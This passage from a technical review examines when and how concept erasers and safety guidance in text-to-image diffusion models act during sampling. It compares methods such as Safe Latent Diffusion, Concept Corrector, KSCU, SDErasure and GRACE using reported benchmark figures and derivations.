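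|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.68 | 0.28–2.90 | 7 of 32 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.40 | 0.19–1.61 | 6 of 32 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 0.34–1.02 | 75 of 250 |

EDM2-XXL used guidance only from step 17 to step 22. Extending guidance to higher noise levels made FID worse, while extending it to lower ones changed little and took extra computation.

A one-dimensional example with a perfect denoiser suggests how strong guidance at high noise can reduce variety. The guidance pushes samples far outside the data, and almost all of them then end up in the same one of the two clusters that fit the condition. Turning guidance off at high noise restores the other cluster. In real images, the same effect makes the model repeat a few standard compositions for each prompt.

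For SDXL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the interval by eye. They applied a guidance weight of 16 from step 10 to step 25 of 32, as σ fell from 5.42 to 0.28. Starting earlier simplified the layout and oversaturated the colours, and starting later made the picture cluttered. On Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, σ = 5.42 is near t = 815, which a sampler with 50 evenly spaced steps reaches after nine updates. The same starting noise level therefore comes after 31% of the steps in the 32-step sampler and 18% in the 50-step one.

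The best interval also depends on how quality is measured. With image features from a different network, DINOv2, the best interval for EDM2-XXL shifted higher, to 0.60–5.00. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues switched guidance on or off at single steps, they consistently underestimated the harm, which seems to build up over consecutive steps. Testing windows separately can miss this buildup, although the windows in Bandara and colleagues' nudity test had nearly additive effects.

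*MAMBO-G* (2025) extends the argument to rectified-flow models. At the first step, the latent contains no information about the picture, so the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions is the same for every seed, and a high guidance weight pushes all images in one generic direction. The method lowers the weight at the start and raises it once the image has some structure.

Early guidance harms ordinary images partly by removing possible outcomes. An eraser is supposed to remove some outcomes, so these results don't mean that it should also wait until the middle of sampling.

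### Why negative prompts act late

In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied negative prompts in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 sampling steps. In one example, the word "glasses" attended to a woman's face within the first four steps when it was in an ordinary prompt, but only at the eighth step when it was in a negative prompt.

To measure this delay, they divided the attention strength of the negative word by that of the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt, such as "woman" when the negative word was "glasses". They averaged this ratio over ten pairs of prompts and ten seeds. The ratio peaked at about step 5 for nouns and levelled off at about step 10 for adjectives such as "rusty".

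The guidance formula explains the delay. The network makes the two predictions separately from the same latent, and the formula combines them only by subtraction. The prediction for "glasses" isn't conditioned on the word "woman", so it can't place glasses on a face until the latent contains one. Ban and colleagues propose that the negative prediction then deletes the object by forming it in the same place as the positive prediction, so that the two cancel. In their examples, a potted plant disappeared when attention located it between steps 4 and 7, but another survived when this happened only at step 8. These few examples are consistent with the proposed mechanism but don't establish it.

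Applying a negative prompt too early can create the object it is meant to remove. In one case, the prompt alone produced no glasses, but adding "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps produced them. Ban and colleagues call this reverse activation and explain it as an overshoot. Against a plain sky, subtracting the features of a tower leaves a tower-shaped pattern, much as adding them would. The network's prompted prediction then starts to shift towards a tower. The negative prompt suppresses this shift while it is active, but the tower can form once it stops.

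They tested the first part of this explanation on five pairs of prompts and found that a negative prompt shifted the positive prediction towards the object. For the second part, they point out that successive noise predictions are up to 99.5% similar, so the shift should persist. That evidence is weak, because a very noisy latent changes little from one step to the next, and its noise predictions would be similar even if no object were forming.

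They also varied the start and counted how many consecutive steps were needed to remove an object. In one example, removal took about ten steps from the first step but only about four from the sixth. After step 11, the negative prompt no longer worked. They therefore settled on steps 5 to 15, roughly t = 830 to 500, and compared this window with a negative prompt that was active throughout. The test used 1,000 captions from each of six collections, with five seeds per caption:

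| Judge | Removed, full run | Removed, steps 5–15 | Windowed image closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (a vision-language model) | 63% | 54% | 83% |
| People | 80% | 65% | 88% |

(The paper's caption swaps the two removal columns, but the reported ratios fit only this order.) The loss may be acceptable in photo editing because more of the picture survives, but an eraser limited to this window would miss roughly one in six of the objects that a full-length negative prompt would remove.

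### The warm-up in Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion starts late for the same reason, to preserve the composition. Schramowski and colleagues recommend that the warm-up should last no more than half the run. Their four settings, for about 50 steps, are:

| Setting | Warm-up | First guided timestep | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum | Inappropriate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
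| Weak | 15 steps | 700 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 steps | 800 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 steps | 860 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Max | 0 steps | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% |

The settings with shorter warm-ups also have a higher safety scale and threshold, so their better results can't be attributed to timing alone. The threshold determines which elements of the latent the correction affects. At a threshold of 0, the correction affects only elements where the prompt's prediction is below the unsafe text's, and at 1.0 it affects nearly all of them.

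Momentum makes the starting point even less clear-cut, because it builds up during the warm-up, before the sampler applies the correction. If the prompt pushed the sample equally strongly towards unsafe content at every step, the first correction in the strong setting would be about 1.7 times as large as without momentum.

One comparison suggests that starting guidance early isn't enough by itself to suppress unsafe content. When Schramowski and colleagues used their list of unsafe content as an ordinary negative prompt from the first step, 18% of the images were inappropriate, compared with 13% for the strong setting, which starts after a seven-step delay.

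*Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the starting step. It applies one safety direction from different steps of a 50-step run and finds the best balance when starting at step 15. Starting earlier changed the picture's meaning, and starting later had little effect. However, the evidence consists of example images, and the best step varied between prompts.

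Other recent safety methods apply most of their guidance early in sampling. *SP-Guard* (2025) estimates how risky a prompt is by comparing the noise predictions for the prompt and for unsafe text in the first steps. It then guides strongly early on and limits the guidance later to protect quality. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), which concerns diffusion models for text, describes a safety method that applies constant guidance during an initial window and none afterwards. It cites earlier findings that safety guidance harms quality unless it fades during sampling.

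The disagreement with Ban and colleagues arises partly because they wanted to delete one object and keep everything else, whereas a different picture is acceptable in a safety system. None of these methods changes the model's weights, unlike ANT, which trains the weights to reverse guidance.

### Checking the image as it forms

A fixed schedule treats every image alike, including harmless ones. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks each image during sampling. It pauses at 80% and 40% of the noise schedule, which in a 50-step run means after 10 and 30 updates, at about t = 800 and 400. At each pause, it decodes the model's current estimate of the finished image and asks a vision-language model whether the decoded image contains any of the target concepts.

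If it doesn't, sampling continues unchanged. If it does, the remaining steps replace the cross-attention output with

$$(1-M)\cdot A(z_t,c)+M\cdot A'(z_t,c_n)$$

A is the usual output for the user's prompt, and A′ is the output for a replacement text $c_n$, such as "Covered from neck to toe in clothing". The attention weights in A′ are also spread more evenly, because otherwise the start-of-text marker can take up most of the weight. The mask M selects where the replacement applies. After the first check, it covers only the regions that match the target's name. After the second, it covers the whole image because less time is left.

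Early in sampling, the image has little content for a detector to identify, but a late check leaves few steps to correct it. Meng and colleagues measured both effects by running a single check at different points in sampling. Without any check, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced nudity in 61.5% of the test images.

| Updates before the check | Nudity, masked correction | Nudity, whole-image correction |
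|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 13.5% | 12.0% |
| 20 | 22.5% | 22.0% |
| 30 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 40 | 52.5% | 53.5% |

At step 0 the estimate is only a blurred average, so the detector misses almost everything. From the middle of the run it detects nearly all the concepts, so the failures after 30 and 40 updates must come from the correction, which removes only about a third of the nudity at 30 updates. Of the points tested, 10 updates is the best compromise, but the points were ten steps apart, so the optimum could be earlier or later.

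Using both checks leaves nudity in 4.0% of images, compared with 13.5% for the first check alone. The second check therefore fixes most of what the first leaves behind, although it performs poorly by itself. This may be because nudity missed at the first check is less firmly established and easier to change later. The whole-image correction may also finish a change that the masked correction began.

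With both checks, the method gave these results, alongside Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting:

| Target | No eraser | Safe Latent Diffusion | Concept Corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 61.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Shocking content | 95.0% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Birds | 89.5% | 64.0% | 3.5% |
| Couches | 92.5% | 67.0% | 4.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | 99.5% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| Monet's style | 99.0% | 45.5% | 3.5% |

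The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.73 to 30.81, compared with 28.91 for Safe Latent Diffusion. Shocking content remained common, perhaps because it covers many different things, from blood to distorted faces.

In the example images, bodies and birds are recognisable in the early estimates, while Van Gogh's style becomes clear later. Results from weakening the second correction, by limiting it to the mask instead of covering the whole image, are consistent with this. The figure for Monet's style rose from 3.5% to 16.5%, but the figure for birds rose only from 3.5% to 6.5%. This may be because more of the style images depend on the second check, but a regional mask also suits a style poorly at any step, since a style fills the whole picture.

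How late a correction can start also depends on the kind of correction. When Meng and colleagues kept the two checks but responded with negative guidance, 48.5% of the images still contained nudity, compared with 18.5% when the same guidance was applied from the first step. Replacing the attention output after the same checks worked far better, so a failed late correction doesn't show that the concept can no longer be removed.

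The checks increase the time to generate an image from 2.8 to 8.5 seconds, mostly because of the vision-language model. Simpler detectors reduce the total to 4.3 seconds and remove concepts about as well, but Meng and colleagues used those same detectors to score the final images, which favours that version.

### Estimating the concept at every step

The diffusion model can also serve as its own detector. *Semantic Guidance Tuning for Text-To-Image Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to add missing objects, strengthening the guidance towards an object when its guidance direction diverged from that of the whole prompt. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) uses feedback to remove concepts. It estimates the probability p that the latent contains the unwanted concept and scales the negative guidance by p/(1 − p), so the guidance almost disappears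 when the concept seems absent.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that this probability is hard to estimate for free-form text, because "not nudity" isn't one well-defined alternative. They compare noise predictions instead:

$$q_t=\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_-)\|^2$$

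This is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the prediction for the unwanted concept than to the unprompted one. The presence score combines the current step with the completed ones:

$$P_t=\frac{k}{2}\,q_t+\frac1T\sum_{t'>t}\kappa_{t'}\,q_{t'}$$

The weights κ depend on the noise level, and T is the number of steps. The first term looks ahead, because the current prediction also gives an estimate of the finished image, and k sets its weight. If $P_t$ is at or below a limit $P_{\max}$, the sampler leaves the prediction alone. Otherwise it uses

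$$\epsilon^*=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\lambda_0\,\frac{P_t-P_{\max}}{k\|\Delta\|^2}\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_-)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Subtracting $a\Delta$ lowers the score by $ak\|\Delta\|^2$. With $\lambda_0=1$, the formula therefore gives the smallest change that brings the score down to the limit. Choi and colleagues set $\lambda_0=1.8$ on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which deliberately pushes the score below the limit.

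Some of their results for nudity on that model, with 50 steps, are below. FID here measures distance from the unedited model's images for 1,000 ordinary captions.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| Negative prompt | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.1 |

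Concept Removal Guidance changes ordinary images less than the other two methods and removes more nudity in two of the three tests. But Choi and colleagues chose the words of their negative prompt by scoring candidates on images from P4D and MMA, two of the test sets. With words from a language model instead, 5.3% of attacks succeeded on P4D and 27.1% on MMA, so the choice of words explains only part of the advantage.

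These rates also can't be combined with those of Bandara and colleagues. Safe Latent Diffusion's strong setting let through 91.4% of P4D prompts in Choi and colleagues' test but 11.7% in Bandara and colleagues'. The unedited model's rates also differed, at 85.4% in the first test and 69.8% in the second, so the prompts, the detector's settings or both were probably different.

The method also works on artistic styles and faces. In a test with 30 people, the share of images they attributed to Van Gogh fell from 84% to 26% with the method and to 38% with a negative prompt. When the method targeted Brad Pitt's face in SDXL, one vision-language model recognised him in none of the resulting images and another in 25%.

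Guidance begins only once the score exceeds the limit $P_{\max}$, so the limit acts somewhat like a start time that varies between images. Lowering it from 30 to 0 reduced attack success on MMA from 16.4% to 7.9%, but worsened FID from 36.1 to 52.1 because the correction affected more harmless images. Continuous checking therefore still involves a trade-off between acting on weak early evidence and waiting for stronger evidence.

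The current step also needs enough weight. Reducing k from 16 to 2, and scaling the limit to match, raised attack success on P4D from 2.6% to 12.6%. Choi and colleagues conclude that looking ahead is important. Another possible reason is that the sum over earlier steps uses the corrected predictions. Successful early corrections lower that sum, so giving it too much weight could switch the guidance off while the prompt is still steering sampling towards the target.

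Estimating the concept this way requires one extra noise prediction per step, which raises the time per image from 3.2 to 4.8 seconds. It also requires enough steps to respond to the estimate, and fast models that finish in four steps leave few. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) reports that SGF, which normally guides only during the first 20% of sampling, has no guided step in such a model. The paper's comparison therefore had to apply SGF throughout the run.

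## Training an eraser on selected timesteps

Guidance erases a concept only while it is running, and anyone who controls the sampler can turn it off. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead, which makes the timing of the erasure harder to control. A developer can train only on latents from a chosen window of timesteps, but the trained weights are then used at every sampling step. Developers have reported successful erasure with very different windows, from the first step alone to the last fifth of the run.

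### KSCU trains on the later steps

In *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) expected the later steps to matter most for erasure because those steps refine high-frequency detail. In a pilot experiment, they applied Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) to Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on only the last 70% of the sampling steps with 70% of the usual number of updates. For unsafe content, this kept about 95% of the accuracy that ESD reaches when trained on all steps.

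The pilot shows that ESD largely doesn't need the first 30% of the steps. The paper concludes that later steps contribute more, but the pilot doesn't show this because it didn't compare them with an early window of the same length.

KSCU (key step concept unlearning) uses a different window of timesteps for each kind of concept. The timesteps below assume 50 evenly spaced steps.

| Target | Steps trained | Timesteps | Signal share at the start of the window | Updates | Layers trained |
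|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Last 70% | 700–0 | 8% | 750 | All except cross-attention |
| Object classes | Last 70% | 700–0 | 8% | 700 | Cross-attention |
| Styles | Last 50% | 500–0 | 28% | 500 | Cross-attention |
| Individual people and objects | Last 20% | 200–0 | 76% | 200 | Cross-attention |

Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the high-frequency detail is enough to turn one individual person or object into another. They chose the windows empirically but published an ablation only for nudity, so the order in the table is weak evidence about when each kind of concept forms. The number of updates also changes with the window.

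Within a window, KSCU gives later steps more training. It trains on every step from the start of the window to the end of the run, and after a set number of passes it moves the start one step later. For example, if it moved the start after every five passes, 750 updates would cover step 15 five times and step 50 twenty-one times.

The main loss is ESD's, with η = 1, so the model learns to reverse the condition direction. KSCU also varies the wording of the training prompts and adds noise to their text vectors, so that the erasure covers more ways of asking for the concept. A second loss term concerns the unprompted prediction:

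$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\lambda_t\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)]\Big)\right\|^2,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{1000-t}{200{,}000}$$

This term keeps the unprompted prediction close to the original but moves it away from the target by at most half a percent of the condition direction. It was included because of a test with the prompt "nudity woman", in which the original model received no prompt for the last 10 of 50 steps and still continued towards a nude image. By then the network can finish the body from the latent alone. The term has a weight of only 0.0001 in the total loss, so it probably has little effect.

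### What happens when the window starts earlier or later

Zhang and colleagues tried four starting points for erasing nudity. They used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in images generated from 931 sexual prompts in I2P. The unedited model produced 575.

| Training starts at step | Timestep | Body parts removed | P4D attack success | UnlearnDiffAtk attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
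| 0 | 1,000 | 96.0% | 26.7% | 54.5% | 18.8 |
| 10 | 800 | 96.1% | 23.0% | 48.1% | 14.3 |
| 15 | 700 | 96.5% | 23.2% | 47.2% | 14.1 |
| 20 | 600 | 79.7% | 59.2% | 85.3% | 15.7 |

The first three settings leave between 20 and 23 detections, so they erase nudity about equally well. Leaving out the first ten steps improves image quality, lowering FID from 18.8 to 14.3, but leaving out another five barely improves it further.

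Starting at step 20 leaves about 117 detections and more than doubles the success of P4D attacks. The five steps this leaves out lie between t = 700 and t = 600, where noise still makes up more than four fifths of the variance. KSCU trains on these steps less than on any others in its window. If nudity depended on high-frequency detail, training from step 20 onwards should have been enough. The beginning of this "late" window therefore seems to matter most, although the paper gives no margins of error, and moving the start also changes how often KSCU trains on the remaining steps.

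With its default settings, ESD removed 88.2% of the body parts, and 39.3% of P4D attacks succeeded against it. KSCU did better on both measures even when it trained on all steps, so training on a window of steps can't explain most of the improvement in erasure. The varied prompts explain some of it, since without them KSCU's removal rate fell to 92.5% and 30.3% of P4D attacks succeeded.

The results for styles and objects are even closer. On ten styles from UnlearnCanvas, a collection of pictures in many artistic styles, both methods removed the target style completely. KSCU preserved the other styles slightly better, at 88.7% compared with 85.7% for ESD. On ten object classes, KSCU removed 70.0% and ESD removed 68.6%. KSCU therefore matches ESD with fewer updates, but the two methods differ in their loss and prompts as well as in the window.

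Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, also confines edits to the later stages of denoising.

### ANT protects the early predictions

ANT, a fine-tuning method from 2025, also reverses the condition direction from the middle of sampling onwards, but its loss explicitly protects the model's behaviour before then. Its developers found that reversing the direction at this stage can change the content while preserving the structure that forms earlier. They wanted to avoid two weaknesses of older methods. Pushing away from a concept without naming a replacement, as ESD does, can disrupt sampling and cause visual artefacts. Training towards a replacement, as Kumari and colleagues do, requires choosing a suitable one.

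In the notation of the ESD loss, an objective of this kind trains the prompted prediction towards

$$\begin{cases}\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) & t>t'\\[4pt] \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)] & t\le t'\end{cases}$$

In this simplified form, the reversal begins at timestep t′. The model should respond to the target's name as it did before erasure at timesteps above t′, but the name should push sampling away from the target below t′.

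Under the upper line, the model keeps building the target during the early steps, and the reversal then has to undo this. Görgün and colleagues' deletion experiments suggest that switching to a neutral prompt often comes too late to remove the target. A reversed prediction pushes harder, but if t′ is too low, the latent may already contain a clear version of the target, and reversing the direction could distort it without replacing it.

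In Bandara and colleagues' comparison, ANT resisted P4D attacks better than ESD but did slightly worse on ordinary I2P prompts. A method can therefore protect the early predictions and still substantially erase nudity. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the protection helps or hurts.

### SDErasure looks for critical timesteps

KSCU assigns one window to all styles and one to all object classes, although Bandara and colleagues found that individual concepts often differed from their category's average by several steps. In *SDErasure* (ICLR 2026), Miao, Fang and colleagues instead choose timesteps for each concept. They argue that generating a concept depends on a narrow set of critical timesteps, which they find with a diffusion classifier.

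A diffusion classifier turns an image generator into a recogniser. It adds known noise to an image and has the model predict that noise with several different prompts. The prompt that gives the smallest error is the best description of the image. Classifiers of this kind usually combine many timesteps, but the errors can also be compared at one timestep at a time. For images that show the target c and an alternative description c′, the gap is

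$$G(t)=\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\|^2-\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\|^2$$

A large gap means the model's prediction at timestep t depends strongly on whether the prompt names the target. One way to select timesteps is to rank them by a signal like this and train the eraser on the highest-ranking ones.

However, the timestep with the largest gap isn't necessarily the one at which sampling commits to the concept. The Gaussian clusters from the earlier sections show why. Suppose that c and c′ each describe one cluster with a standard deviation of 1, and that their means are d apart. With a perfect network, the two noise predictions differ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,d$, so

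$$G(t)=\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,d^2$$

The gap is largest when signal and noise are equal, near t = 355. The distance d between the clusters doesn't change this, but it does affect when a sample settles into one of them. For d = 20, settling is already well under way near t = 930, where the gap is about 24 times smaller than at its peak. A rule based on the raw gap would therefore select timesteps long after the sample has settled. Rescaling the errors at each noise level would select different timesteps. A classifier can show at which timesteps the target's name affects the prediction, but finding out when it affects the finished image still requires an intervention.

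After choosing the timesteps, SDErasure trains the model's prediction for the target concept to match its prediction for another concept, using a loss that Miao and colleagues call score rematching. A variant of this loss needs no replacement concept. Two more losses protect image quality by preserving the early predictions and retaining unrelated concepts. Miao and colleagues report that SDErasure lowers FID from 9.51 to 6.74 while removing the target. In Bandara and colleagues' tests, it resisted attacks better than ESD in six of seven table columns, so choosing timesteps for each concept appears compatible with strong erasure. Measuring how much the selection itself helps would require training with the same losses on randomly chosen timesteps.

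### TRCE trains on the first half

The coarse-to-fine view of sampling led Zhang and colleagues to train on late sampling steps, but *TRCE* (2025) uses the same view to argue for training on early ones. If a model first outlines the main regions of an image and fills in the details after a turning point, an eraser can steer it towards a safe image before the details appear.

TRCE works in two stages. It first edits the cross-attention matrices in closed form so that prompts with unsafe content behave like similar prompts with safe content. This edit changes how the network reads not just the unsafe keyword but also the end-of-prompt marker, whose vector carries information about the whole prompt. TRCE then fine-tunes the model to deal with the remaining unsafe content. A reference model supplies a safe and an unsafe prediction for the same latent, and the loss steers the edited model's prediction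 towards the safe one.

*TRCE* generates 100 images with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and saves the latent at each of 50 steps. It then fine-tunes the model on latents drawn evenly from steps 0 to 25, or about t = 1,000 to 500. This stage changes the self-attention layers and the query matrices in cross-attention, which process the partly denoised image. A further 2,000 samples made with an empty prompt help preserve the model's other abilities.

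The early window applies only to TRCE's fine-tuning. The closed-form edit changes matrices that the model uses at every step, so TRCE as a whole acts throughout sampling. Its success can't show that training on the first half alone would be enough.

### Concept Acupuncturist trains on one step

In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) train on the earliest possible window. This was unavoidable with the model they chose for their main experiments, SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that can produce an image in a single step.

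The method uses sparse autoencoders to find the cross-attention block and the features most closely associated with a concept. It multiplies those features by a negative number and converts the result back into an output for that block. The block then trains on pairs of original inputs and corrected outputs, learning to produce the corrected outputs directly. A second set of pairs, from prompts without the concept, trains it to leave other content unchanged. Since the pairs are stored in advance, training needs no further image generation.

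Xiahou and colleagues trained with one-step generation, then tested the edited model with one and four steps. The table shows how often an image classifier still detected the concept.

| Concept | One step, unedited | One step, edited | Four steps, unedited | Four steps, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 92.6% | 5.8% | 88.4% | 2.4% |
| Van Gogh's style | 42.3% | 4.1% | 92.3% | 37.5% |
| Churches | 98.4% | 15.6% | 99.2% | 29.6% |
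| Parachutes | 98.4% | 54.4% | 98.0% | 54.0% |

Nudity stays erased when the edited model takes extra steps, but Van Gogh's style often returns. The unedited model also produces the style much more often with four steps than with one, so the later steps evidently add to it. This fits Bandara and colleagues' finding that prompts contribute to styles for longer than to unsafe content. However, Xiahou and colleagues point out that the classifier for Van Gogh's style doesn't always agree with human perception.

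They also show example images in which the erasure persists in runs of up to 30 steps, and explain this by citing Tinaz and colleagues' evidence that early steps set the layout. But the edited block stays in place for the whole run, so it may also be suppressing the concept in later steps. For the ordinary SDXL, the training data come from every fifth step of a 30-step run, and for Stable Diffusion 1.4, from every tenth step of a 50-step run. Training on those models therefore covers the whole run rather than only the early steps.

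ESD had almost no effect on SDXL-Turbo when Xiahou and colleagues trained and tested it with one step. Nudity remained at 92.6%, and ordinary images hardly changed. The result provides little evidence about early erasure because the training had barely altered the model.

### GRACE trains in the middle

In *GRACE*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) train on timesteps from t = 800, where the signal share is about 4%, down to t = 400, where it is about 43%. They exclude higher timesteps because very noisy latents contain little semantic information, and lower ones because they leave little room to change the content.

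GRACE's loss gives a practical reason to avoid the noisiest latents. The method leaves the original weights frozen and adds small trainable modules, called adapters, to some layers. During training, it decodes the model's current estimate of the clean image and compares that estimate with the prompt in CLIP's vector space, after removing the target from the prompt. If $e_c$ and $e_s$ are the vectors for the prompt and the target, each of length one, the comparison uses

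$$e_{\text{safe}}\propto e_c-(e_c^{T}e_s)\,e_s$$

The subtraction removes the part of the prompt's vector that points towards the target. Training then brings the image's vector closer to $e_{\text{safe}}$. At very high noise, the estimated image is too blurred for CLIP to compare well. This is a limitation of the training signal and doesn't mean the model's early predictions are unimportant.

A second loss term penalises changes outside the directions that the target uses inside the network. During sampling, GRACE measures how strongly the current features point in those directions and adjusts the adapters accordingly. It also multiplies their output by

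$$\eta(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(t-t_{\text{start}})}}$$

Here t counts down through the 50 sampling steps. With β = 1, the factor rises from 5% to 95% over about six steps around $t_{\text{start}}$, then stays high until the end of the run.

To test timing, Gong and colleagues vary $t_{\text{start}}$ and keep the training window fixed. Switching the adapters on earlier removes more of the target but harms related concepts and general quality, while switching them on later can leave too much of the target. They therefore choose a separate starting point for each concept. The adapters remain active below t = 400, so for up to two fifths of the run they work at noise levels they never trained on. This is possible only because what they learn at the middle timesteps carries over, at least partly, to the final ones.

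In the method's ablation tests, the edited model produced no nudity on ordinary prompts, but text vectors optimised to restore nudity succeeded 41.5% of the time, compared with 92.0% on the unedited model. No test compares training on t = 400 to 800 with training on another window, so the effect of that choice on either result is unknown.

### Why late training can remove a concept that forms early

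Bandara and colleagues found that about two thirds of the concept energy for nudity accumulates in the first third of sampling, and that suppressing it then removes far more nudity than suppressing it later. KSCU leaves nearly the same third out of training, yet removes 96.5% of nudity detections. For styles, it starts training halfway through the run, after more than half of the average style's energy has accumulated, and still removes all ten styles.

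Part of the explanation is that the interventions differ in strength. Bandara and colleagues' method blocks the prompt's contribution, so the sampler stops moving towards nudity. KSCU, like ESD, trains the model to reverse that contribution, so it can undo some of the earlier movement, which blocking can't.

KSCU's window for nudity also starts earlier than "late" suggests, at t = 700, when only 8% of the latent's variance is signal. In the Gaussian example, a choice between clusters 5 standard deviations apart is well under way only by about t = 600. If naked and clothed versions of a body are similarly close, an eraser that starts at t = 700 is early enough to determine which one forms.

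Meng and colleagues' safety checks support this account, because they change no weights and can't affect the steps before the check. A single correction removed most of the nudity when it started after 10 of 50 updates, and later corrections removed less. KSCU also works much less well when training starts at step 20. The two studies used different models and measures, but both show that nudity can still be changed after the first fifth of sampling and becomes harder to change soon afterwards.

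This account doesn't explain the result from KSCU's shortest window. To erase the Eiffel Tower, KSCU trains only on the last 20% of the steps, from t = 200, when the latent is already 76% signal. In the example image, a highway replaces the tower. A model that followed its original predictions for the first 40 of 50 steps would already have drawn the tower, and ten steps at low noise would hardly be enough to turn it into a road. The edited model must therefore have behaved differently at timesteps it was never trained on. This is one of only four examples, but it is hard to explain otherwise.

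### Training at one timestep changes the others

A single linear layer shows how such spillover works. Let $x_t$ be the layer's input at timestep t, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. An ordinary gradient step with learning rate r changes the weight matrix W by $-r\,g\,x_t^{T}$. At another timestep s, the layer's output for an input $x_s$ then changes by

$$\Delta W\,x_s=-r\,(x_t^{T}x_s)\,g$$

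If the inputs at the two timesteps are the same, the output changes by the same amount at both. If they are perpendicular, the output at s doesn't change.

In cross-attention, the keys and values depend only on the text, so if training at t = 100 changes those for "Eiffel Tower", the change also applies at t = 1,000. The training window affects which changes are learned but can't limit when they apply. KSCU trains the cross-attention layers for objects, styles and individuals, so much of its erasure may act from the first step, as it does in Unified Concept Editing.

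For nudity, KSCU trains the other layers, whose inputs depend on the latent and the timestep. Training these layers at one timestep should therefore affect neighbouring timesteps more than distant ones. Yeung and colleagues found that activations can be largely predicted from those ten steps earlier, which suggests considerable overlap between neighbours, although predictable activations aren't necessarily similar.

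ANT and SDErasure are also designed to limit spillover. Both include a loss that preserves early predictions, which would be unnecessary if training on later timesteps didn't affect them. Concept Acupuncturist seems to rely on spillover in the opposite direction, from the first step to later ones.

Spillover between timesteps is only partial. If training at any timestep changed all the others equally, KSCU would erase nudity equally well whether training started at step 15 or step 20, and FID wouldn't be so much worse when training includes the first ten steps. But the ablation can't explain why starting at step 15 works and starting at step 20 doesn't. The steps between them may be decisive for nudity, or training on them may change predictions at t = 800 and above that training from step 20 doesn't change.

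### An experiment to separate the two effects

Switching between the original and the edited model partway through sampling could show where the erasure happens. For KSCU's nudity eraser, the switch would come after step 15, exactly where the training window begins. The two explanations then predict different results:

| Model for the first 15 steps | Model for the other 35 | If the trained steps do the erasing | If spillover does the erasing |
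|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Nudity appears | Nudity appears |
| Original | Edited | Nudity disappears | Nudity appears |
| Edited | Original | Nudity appears | Nudity disappears |
| Edited | Edited | Nudity disappears | Nudity disappears |

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* uses a similar procedure to test whether erased concepts can return. It runs the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, then the erased model for the rest. Running the edited model first and the original second would test spillover directly, because the edited model would then run only at timesteps it was never trained on.

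Both mixed runs need a control. When the original model finishes the image with the original prompt, it can put nudity back even if the edited model had prevented it. The last 35 steps should therefore also be run with a neutral prompt. The result should be compared with a run in which the original model performs every step and the prompt changes at the same point.

The opposite order has a different problem, because KSCU trains on latents that the model generates during its own training. As the erasure progresses, those latents may contain less and less of the target. A latent from the original model could then be unlike any used late in training. If nudity appeared, the cause might be this mismatch rather than a lack of time to remove it. Training a second version on latents from the original model, as TRCE does, would show how much the mismatch matters.

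Researchers could also measure spillover without judging any images. They would give both models the same latent and calculate how much of the original condition direction the edited model has lost:

$$S(t)=\frac{\big\langle \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t),\ d_t\big\rangle}{\|d_t\|^2},\qquad d_t=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)$$

S is 0 if the edited model follows the prompt as before and 1 if the prompt no longer moves its prediction towards the target. With η = 1, S reaches 2 when the model has fully learned the reversal. Any value clearly above 0 at timesteps outside the training window is spillover. For KSCU's nudity eraser, S should fall towards 0 above t = 700 if most of the erasure happens at the trained steps. For its style and instance erasers, which change the keys and values, S should stay well above 0 up to t = 1,000.

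## Resuming from a partly denoised image: why erasure limited to some steps leaks

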